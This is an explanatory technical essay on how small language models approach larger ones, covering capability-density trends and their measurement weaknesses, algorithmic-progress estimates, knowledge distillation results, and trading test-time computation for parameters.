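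Better data can raise a model's score by helping it learn the same skill with fewer parameters, or by resembling the test more closely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, collected scores that suggest the second effect plays some part. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 31% of OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023. But on LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, Phi-3 Medium was rated 1,201 and GPT-4 was rated 1,275. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time. The comparison isn't conclusive, because voters also care about style, and both GPQA Diamond scores are close to the 25% that a model would get by guessing.

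### Projecting the trend to December 2026

There are 46 months between February 2023 and December 2026, or about 13 doublings at 3.5 months each. That multiplies density by about 9,000, so a model with about 7 million parameters should now match Llama-1 65B.

This would be a very small model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 256, the embedding table alone would need 12.8 million parameters. Even without counting the table, the model would be only slightly larger than the smallest of Xiao's reference models. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 14 million bits of factual knowledge, a thousandth of what Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks. A model that small is unlikely to score 63% on MMLU.

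The K2-Horizon family, released in 2026, suggests that the size needed for a given score on this test has fallen much more slowly than the trend predicted. Its smallest model has 0.9 billion parameters, about 125 times the predicted size, and scored only 44.4% on MMLU. The next smallest has 3.7 billion and scored 80.7%. Interpolating between them suggests that about 2 billion parameters would be enough to match Llama-1 65B. The estimate is rough, partly because the smallest model was trained on less text, and another developer's model may do better at the same size. A reduction from 65 billion to 2 billion is only about 33-fold, or one halving every nine months.

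Most of that reduction came early. Phi-3-mini passed Llama-1 65B's score after 14 months with 3.8 billion parameters, so the number of parameters needed halved every 3.4 months, almost exactly on trend. Going from 3.8 billion to 2 billion would be less than one further halving, while the trend predicts about nine more by December 2026.

The same problem arises within the period the original data cover, so it does not come only from extrapolating well past that period to 2026. The trend implies that by April 2025 a model with about 380 million parameters should match Llama-1 65B. This prediction assumes that density does not depend on size. If very small models have lower densities than medium-sized ones, the maximum density could keep rising without a 380-million-parameter model matching Llama-1 65B.

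Programming scores suggest a faster rise. Meta reported 37.7% on MBPP for Llama-1 65B, while the smallest K2-Horizon model, which is 72 times smaller, scored 53.2%. The two developers may have run the test differently, but the gap is large. The contrast with MMLU fits the division between facts and skills, since MMLU depends more on stored knowledge than MBPP does. Neither result is close to a 9,000-fold reduction.

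### Weaknesses in the measurement

The reference models are much smaller than the models they are used to measure. Gemma-2-9B's effective size of about 27 billion parameters is 33 times that of the largest reference model. That reference model was trained on no more than 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the 1 trillion in the formula. Small errors in the fitted exponents can therefore become large errors in density. The researchers tested their curve for predicting scores from loss on two models with tens of billions of parameters, and it worked well, but that test doesn't cover the step from size to loss, where most of the extrapolation happens. Their formula for loss also lacks Chinchilla's constant $E$, so it implies that a large enough model trained on enough text would have no loss.

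The published widths and layer numbers of the reference models give exactly the stated parameter totals only if the embedding table is left out. Leaving it out may also have distorted the slope, as in Kaplan's scaling law, especially if the researchers used full parameter counts for the models they measured.

#### Contamination

A model's training text may contain benchmark questions or close imitations of them. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this by testing models before post-training, since the examples developers use to teach instruction-following may resemble test questions. They concede that many developers now also include such examples in the main training run, so the density estimates are still inaccurate. They propose measuring density on newly written tests.

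Contamination matters more near the top of the S-shaped curve, where scores rise slowly, than in the steep middle. In the K2-Horizon family, going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised MMLU by only 4.8 points, so five points gained through contamination would multiply a model's effective size by almost five. Between 0.9 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, where scores rise steeply, the same five points would add only about 20% to effective size. A benchmark that most good models have nearly mastered is therefore a poor basis for estimating density, even if contamination is slight.

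*How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. This is indirect evidence of the problem, because we would expect a longer lag on private benchmarks if developers of open models had fitted them more closely to the public tests. But the private benchmarks may be harder for these models for some other reason, and the comparison covers open models of all sizes.

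#### Counting only the best models

The trend follows the highest density measured by each date, which can rise through luck alone. Suppose 29 models all had the same true density, and each measurement was typically off by a factor of two. The first model's measurement would be about right on average, but the highest of the 29 would be around four times too high, so chance could add as many as two doublings to the trend. The fit's $R^2$ of 0.912 is weak evidence against this, because a series of records can only go up and will nearly always correlate with time.

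Using the maximum density is still reasonable for a claim about what developers can achieve, because Llama-3.1-405B's low density doesn't prevent another team from building a compact model. But the growth rate describes a few exceptional models, so a buyer can't assume that a typical new model follows it.

#### The company behind the small models

Several of the researchers work at ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models with the Tsinghua group. The company benefits if customers believe that small models are rapidly catching up. The paper uses MiniCPM for its leading example, one of its densest models, the training text for its reference models, and the models used for the score curve.

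The affiliation appears on the paper's first page. The researchers say that the growth rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models they choose. The reference model probably affects the level of density more than its growth. If a different reference doubled every model's effective size, the doubling time would stay the same. Google's Gemma-2-9B also did about as well as the best MiniCPM model, so the trend doesn't rely only on the company's products.

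Sturgeon and Chan are harsher and call the result suspicious. They say that the in-house reference models are tiny, that the analysis doesn't control for obvious confounding factors, and that its statistical choices exaggerate the result's significance. They don't explain the last two criticisms, so those are hard to judge.

### The smallest model that passes a test

A simpler measure, which needs no reference models, is the size of the smallest model to pass a fixed score. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks this for a score of 60% on MMLU. The smallest model to pass was Google's PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion parameters, and phi-3-mini in 2024, with 3.8 billion. That is a 142-fold reduction in two years, or a halving every 3.4 months, which closely matches the densing law.

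The agreement depends on the starting point. Chinchilla, released the same spring as PaLM, scored 67.6% with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold and the halving time is about six months. PaLM was inefficient for its size, so starting from it counts the correction of that inefficiency as progress.

A similar problem affects comparisons with Llama-3.1-405B. Among the models in one dataset with good estimates of training computation, it was the first to reach 25 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, in July 2024. A year later LG's EXAONE 4.0 reached the same level with 1.2 billion parameters, about 340 times fewer. The example comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, where a critic wrote of EXAONE, "No idea what's going on with that model." Post-training and long written reasoning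 may explain part of its score. Xiao and colleagues excluded both from their measurements and suggest that a future version should count the computation a model uses to answer instead of its parameters.

### The frontier on one graphics card

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used an RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, and allowed models of up to 40 billion parameters.

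OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond and 84% on MMLU-Pro. In July 2025, the 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% and 82%. Scores also rose quickly among models of nearly the same size. Gemma 2 27B had scored 36% and 57% on the same tests in June 2024.

To convert a delay in months into a growth rate for density, we need the size of the frontier model, and OpenAI hasn't published o1's. Epoch's table lists 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. If that figure is right, Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4's LMArena rating a year later with 67 times fewer parameters, which would mean that the number of parameters needed to match it halved every two months. However, this estimate counts all of GPT-4's parameters and uses only one pair of models.

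Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be longer. Epoch's newer estimate is that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That estimate includes models of any size, so it doesn't measure the delay for models that fit on a consumer card.

### Training computation for a fixed capability

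Most research on algorithmic progress estimates how much less computation is needed each year to train a model of a given capability, and the estimates vary widely.

Ho and others (2024) found that the computation needed in the main training run to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also based on research from 2024. Epoch AI later estimated a sixfold reduction, using its own index of benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models and found reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers had few pairs to compare and consider the method quite unreliable.

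The highest estimate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. For each level on the Intelligence Index, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new low for the training computation used to reach that level. Between 2023 and 2025, the median reduction in training computation across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported levels was almost 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

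A critic replied that such a wide range showed the method was unreliable, and that Llama-3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result because both had used enormous computation to make up for inefficient training. The author removed the two models, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16. The critic accepted this but maintained that contamination and the spread of reasoning training made the estimates too high. Newer models often use more computation on each answer, which training computation doesn't include. The author expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

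Prices give another measure of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the estimate falls to about a factor of 3 a year for open models alone, after adjusting for falling hardware prices.

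| Estimate | Held fixed | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densing law, to April 2025 | average score on five benchmarks | parameters | 11 |
| AI Index, from PaLM | 60% on MMLU | parameters | 12 |
| The same, from Chinchilla | 60% on MMLU | parameters | 4 |
| Llama-1 65B to K2-Horizon | about 63% on MMLU | parameters | 2.5 |
| Ho and others | capability before post-training | training computation | 3 |
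| Epoch AI | score on its own index | training computation | 6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | capability level | training computation | 10 (range 2–400) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress* | Intelligence Index score | training computation | 16–60 |
| *The Price of Progress* | benchmark score | price | 5–10 |

The rates for computation aren't directly comparable with those for parameters, because training computation also depends on the number of tokens. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability ninefold, and developers keep the same number of tokens per parameter, then parameters and tokens each fall only threefold. On that assumption, the table's rates for training computation would correspond to reductions in parameters of about 1.7-fold a year at the low end and 8-fold at the high end. For parameters to fall 11-fold a year, algorithms would have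 to cut computation more than 100-fold a year.

Even the fastest of these estimates therefore can't alone explain the densing law's rate. Some of the difference can come from training small models on more tokens per parameter, as the 8-billion-parameter example shows, and some from overfitting to benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates for the main training run and concludes that progress is fast, on the order of severalfold a year, but that the exact figures shouldn't be trusted.

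Progress may also be slower for the smallest models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes, the switch from an older network design to the transformer and the move from Kaplan's training ratio to Chinchilla's. The paper estimates that better algorithms brought a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade at the largest scales, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for training runs of $10^{16}$ operations. Xiao's smallest reference model, with 5.2 million parameters, used almost exactly that much computation in its longest run. A model with 7 million parameters could train for far longer, but if gains at this scale are so small, the record densities of models with billions of parameters are weak evidence of how capable it could become.

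## How much of a large model's capability can be distilled into a small one?

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. This gives a fairly direct test of whether a capability needs a large model. If a student with 2 billion parameters can do something that its 600-billion-parameter teacher does, then 2 billion parameters are enough for it. A student's failure is weaker evidence that the capability needs a larger model, because the training may have been too short or the teacher a poor match.

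### Softened probabilities

The method got its name and its usual form from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A network gives each possible answer $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher has only three words with which to complete "He drove to work in his …":

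| Word | Score | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 12 | 99.75% | 67% |
| truck | 6 | 0.25% | 24% |
| carrot | 0 | 0.0006% | 9% |

If the text continues with "car", ordinary training rewards only the probability the model gives to "car". The teacher's probabilities also show that "truck" is a much more sensible mistake than "carrot". At a temperature of 1, this information hardly affects the loss. A student that swapped the scores of "truck" and "carrot" would have a loss only 0.02 bits higher than one that copied the teacher exactly. At a temperature of 6, the difference is 0.22 bits.

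The student therefore trains on a combination of two penalties:

$$-\,w\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; (1-w)\,\log q_{\text{correct}}^{(1)}.$$

The left term compares the student's probabilities $q$ with the teacher's probabilities $p$, both at the high temperature. The right term is the ordinary loss on the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a large $w$, which puts most of the weight on imitation. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

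In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A network with about half as many parameters made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's output probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

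### Learning from written reasoning

Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so developers often use a simpler method, training the student on the teacher's answers as if they were ordinary text. For reasoning tasks, the teacher writes out its working, and developers can discard solutions that end in a wrong answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on text the teacher has already written is still the most common method.

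Its weakness is that the student only practises continuing the teacher's work. When the student works alone, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and it has had no practice in recovering from them. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student produce the text:

1. The student writes its own solution to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the solution and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
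3. Training makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the teacher favours, and less likely to write the others.

Most versions minimise the reverse KL divergence, $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, where $q$ is again the student's probability and $p$ the teacher's. Each token is weighted by the student's probability, so training mainly corrects what the student already tends to write. The forward version, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, also penalises the student heavily for leaving out something the teacher would write.

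### Style without knowledge

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT made distillation seem unlikely to work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

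But on benchmarks of exam questions, factual recall and programming, the imitation models scored no higher than the models they were fine-tuned from, and sometimes lower. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise often missed the errors.

Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, the models came close to ChatGPT on that test. The pairs can't have contained many of the facts in the test, so the training probably taught the models to answer such questions using facts they already had.

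Gudibande and colleagues attributed imitation's poor results to weak starting models and too little data, since the imitation text was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus. Developers have since used stronger starting models and more data, and have moved from copying chat answers to copying long, checked reasoning. The conclusion that imitation is a "false promise" no longer holds for reasoning, although it remains more accurate for factual knowledge.

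### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known success came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Guo, Yang and colleagues used it to produce 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
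|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

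The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and reaches 91% of the teacher's score on AIME, the competition maths test. The smallest student reaches 86% of the teacher's score on the easier MATH-500 but only 36% on AIME, and it scores barely above chance (25%) on GPQA Diamond. How much of the teacher's capability a student keeps therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is. It also depends on the starting model, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

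### Finding a skill and holding it

Guo and colleagues also tried to produce the same skill without a teacher. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps on maths, programming and science problems. It reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the distilled model of the same size. Thirty-two billion parameters were therefore enough for the better reasoning, but reinforcement learning produced it only in the larger model, from which it could then be distilled.

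Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME performance in the researchers' smaller models, a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. As these models wrote longer answers, they began to repeat themselves. The same approach worked at 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and the researchers concluded that it needs a sufficiently large model.

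Another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for its developers' own post-trained version. The size a model needs to discover a skill evidently depends on its earlier training. Still, 22.3% is less than half the score of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, although the two were trained from different base models.

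A successful distillation gives only an upper bound on the size needed, because a better student may turn up later. The 1.5-billion-parameter student fell well short of DeepSeek-R1 on every test. Ten months later, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, a specialised reasoning model of the same size, which beat DeepSeek-R1 on all three reasoning datasets used to compare them. So the earlier student's size can't have been what held it back on problems of that kind.

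Despite these results, developers may still need large models. Guo and colleagues think that surpassing human abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A student also needs a teacher that already has the skill.

### What narrow specialists give up

VibeThinker succeeded on problems whose answers a program can check. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a successor with 3 billion parameters matched leading models on many such tasks. But it remained clearly behind the strongest large models on a benchmark that depends more on knowledge, where it scored 70.2, or 72.9 with an additional technique. Its developers describe it as a probe of how many parameters top-level reasoning requires, not as a replacement for a general model.

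DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a similar profile. It beat GPT-4o on both maths tests in the table, by 20 points on AIME, but scored 16 points lower on both graduate-level science and programming. Someone who needs only competition maths could reasonably choose it, but maths scores alone would overstate how much general capability fits into a model of that size.

Specialisation can also weaken capabilities a model already had. Gudibande and colleagues found that more training on ChatGPT conversations lowered scores on some benchmarks. They attribute this to a conflict between conversational training and the format of the tests.

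### New skill or better use of old skill?

A student model can score higher because it learned something new or because it became more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) separates these effects in students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, trained from Qwen3-8B by on-policy distillation. The models either answered directly or reasoned at length first, in what Qwen calls thinking mode. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

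| Student | Direct answers, before → after | Share of teacher's score | Thinking mode, before → after | Share of teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 43% → 55% | 92% | 53% → 65% | 76% |
| 1.7 billion | 29% → 44% | 74% | 36% → 39% | 46% |
| 0.6 billion | 5% → 33% | 55% | 24% → 29% | 34% |

Distillation mostly made the student models more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time. Before distillation, the researchers let each student try every problem 32 or 48 times and noted which ones it solved at least once. In all 27 combinations of student, benchmark and training route, the student's single-attempt accuracy after distillation was lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once beforehand. Problems it had never solved before accounted for at most an eighth of the gain.

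Part of the small students' shortfall in thinking mode arose because they no longer ended their reasoning, rather than because they couldn't solve the problems. The smallest student often reached the right value early, then kept writing until it ran out of space. In the first responses it wrote during training, the teacher gave a high probability to stopping where the student had stopped, but when a response ran on, the teacher gave stopping a probability of at most about one in ten million throughout. Training kept the stops that followed a correct answer and removed the rest. At the start, 52% of the 4-billion-parameter student's stops followed a correct answer, compared with 4% of the smallest student's, so the smallest student had few stops to keep.

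Distillation can also teach a skill the student lacked. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, using artificial tasks in which the "facts" were random tables that turn two digits into one and the "skill" was combining several lookups. The students could follow a chain, in which each step uses the previous result, but almost never solved a tree, in which separate branches are worked out and then combined. After distillation from a teacher that could do both, they solved 79% of trees with shapes that neither model had met in training, compared with 0.7% for students with an unskilled teacher. The trees used only tables the students already knew, so the improvement was in skill. The skill was simple, however, and may be easier to pass on than advanced mathematics.

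### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The best available teacher is not always the best choice. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities on ordinary web text. Their loss closely followed

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

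$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ the student's parameter count and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, which measures how badly the student imitates its teacher. Beyond some point the second term grows faster than the first shrinks, so a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Larger students can benefit from better teachers before reaching that point.

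The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The gap is therefore a difference in how well the two models can learn, and parameter count is only one possible cause of it.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will have several uses, and if the student's training budget is below a limit that rises with the student's size. With enough text or computation, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to make one student, using all the computation to train the student directly is better. Distillation therefore gets a small model to a good loss sooner, but it doesn't lower the best loss a model of that size can reach.

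*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results concern pretraining on existing text. They may not carry over to reasoning, but studies of reasoning have found similar mismatches. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared long, reflective solutions with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows average scores on five maths tests for students in the Qwen2.5 family.

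| Student (billions) | Long solutions | Short solutions | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, while larger ones learned more from long solutions. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, which was better than training on either kind alone.

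This does not establish a minimum size for learning long reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter student trained on long solutions scored 56.2% on the MATH benchmark. DeepSeek's student was half that size but trained on over 100 times as many examples, and it scored 83.9% on MATH-500, a selection of the same kind of problems. The starting model also matters. Li and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage in a 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialised in maths.

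Small students can get worse when trained on little data. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), three students with 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters learned from 18 teachers, using solutions to at most 2,261 problems. In 41 of the 54 pairings, the student scored lower after training than before. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may also have limited what the students learned.

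A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student in on-policy distillation. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, was the least effective, and a weaker teacher of the student's own size did better. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits a law in which the larger of two teachers with the same score produces the worse student. In pretraining, by contrast, Busbridge and colleagues found that teacher size had no effect of its own.

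### Are distilled models denser?

Developers often make small models by compressing larger ones, through distillation or through pruning, which removes parts of the network. Compression does not always raise capability density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual number of parameters. Xiao and colleagues compared five compressed models, three made from Llama-3.1-8B and two from Gemma-2-27B, with their originals. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suggest that developers had trained the other four too little.

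That may be right, but the comparison puts small models at a disadvantage. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a large model has a higher density than a small one trained on the same text, even if neither is distilled. A compressed model can therefore be less dense than its original and still be better than an ordinary model of its own size. Testing whether compression helped would require comparing the compressed model with one of the same size trained from scratch on the same budget, as Busbridge and colleagues did.

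### Why students miss facts

Facts are harder to distill than skills, but the student's limited capacity is only one possible reason. In Tang and Yang's experiment, some teachers had learned five tables that the students had not been trained on. After distillation, the students answered only 13% of single lookups in those tables correctly, and 0.5% of chained lookups that used them. The tables contain 500 random digits, or about 1,700 bits. Even the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, could store over a billion bits at the measured rate of 2 bits per parameter. The teachers also had the same size and design as their students.

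The training objective caused this failure. When Tang and Yang replaced reverse KL with forward KL, the students learned many more of the facts. Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns very low probability, and the missing fact is often one of these. The same pattern appeared in ordinary language, where on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised scores on competition maths by 6.5 points but left recall of recent facts unchanged.

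Forward KL can also make a student learn fewer facts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall when a 1-billion-parameter student was trained from scratch. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved its reasoning, but it learned fewer facts than it did from ordinary text, even when the teacher was the same size.

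The researchers trace the problem to the teachers' uncertainty. A teacher's predictions are usually confident for the next step in a calculation and much less so for an obscure name or date. By the end of pretraining, the student had already learned 67% of the facts the teacher predicted most confidently, but only 5% of those it predicted least confidently. Most of the facts left to learn were therefore ones on which the teacher gave the weakest guidance. For the least certain facts, distillation pushed the student towards the right token only about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

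One distillation method uses the teacher only for tokens it is confident about and the real text for the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point. After post-training, the student still scored 32% higher on reasoning, and the gap in recall had closed.

Better training can't remove the limit on how many facts a small model can store, however. If both models store 2 bits per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter student can hold about one in 450 of the unrelated facts that a 671-billion-parameter teacher can. Even if the student used all 16 bits of every parameter to store facts, it could hold less than 2% of them. Distillation could therefore transfer only some of those facts, though a developer could choose which ones.

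## When can computation or lookup replace parameters?

Besides distillation, a small model can make up for missing parameters by doing more computation on each question, passing data through the same layers several times, or looking facts up in a separate store.

### More computation per answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. One way to use more of it is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N separate answers and a second model, the verifier, scores them and picks the best. Without a verifier, a program can take the most common answer, which is called majority voting.

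Computation can also replace parameters when a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning means running the whole network 1,000 times. This lets the model build on intermediate results that it could not work out in a single pass.

Sampling helps when the model's right answers are rare but not absent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

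$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 81% when $p$ is 10%, but 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%. If the model never solves the problem, more attempts don't help. The verifier also has to recognise the right answer.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far extra computation can replace model size. They gave 500 competition maths problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2. They chose maths because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs but has difficulty drawing inferences from it.

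The researchers trained a verifier to score every step of a solution, so that a search could drop unpromising solutions early. They also trained the model to revise its own wrong answers. Revision worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they could match best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the computation. This figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

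They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation for training and use. Training takes about $6ND_{\text{train}}$ operations and answering takes $2ND_{\text{use}}$, where each $D$ is a number of tokens. A model $M$ times larger multiplies both amounts by $M$. If the developer trains the smaller model instead, it can spend

$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}\,(M-1)$$

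times as much computation on each answer as it would for a single attempt. For $M = 14$, the three cases they tested work out as follows.

| Tokens in use per training token | Computation per answer, smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times a single attempt |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

Training a smaller model takes less computation than training a larger one, and the difference can be used to answer questions. This leaves a lot of extra computation for each answer if the model is lightly used, but almost none if it is heavily used. The smaller model with extra computation generally did better than the larger one on easy and intermediate problems. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, where extra computation barely helped the smaller one, and this advantage was clearest under heavy use.

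The larger model gave only one answer per problem, with no search or revision. The experiment therefore shows that a developer with a fixed budget may do better with a small model, but it doesn't show that the small model can do everything the large one can.

### Where the exchange stops

Many newer models reason at length by default, so the question is whether several attempts by a small reasoning model can replace one attempt by a larger one. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that allow a rough test. The table shows the percentage of AIME maths competition problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of ten attempts.

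| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024, one attempt | Any of ten | AIME 2025, one attempt | Any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student | 1.5 | 29.6 | 66.7 | 23.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student | 7 | 57.3 | 83.3 | 36.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 22.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 61.3 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.3 |

The smaller DeepSeek student solved more problems in ten attempts than the larger one did in one. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters did not match the 4-billion model in either year, even though its ten attempts took about four times as much computation per token of reasoning as the larger model's single attempt. These figures overstate the small models' performance, because they count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, and a real verifier would miss some correct answers. Each competition has only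 30 problems, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a difference between models.

Longer reasoning has similar limits. Before distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter student in *Solving Without Stopping* scored 36% when it reasoned at length, while the 4-billion-parameter one scored 43% answering directly. Extra reasoning helps even less with rare facts, adding only 2.3 points on average in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

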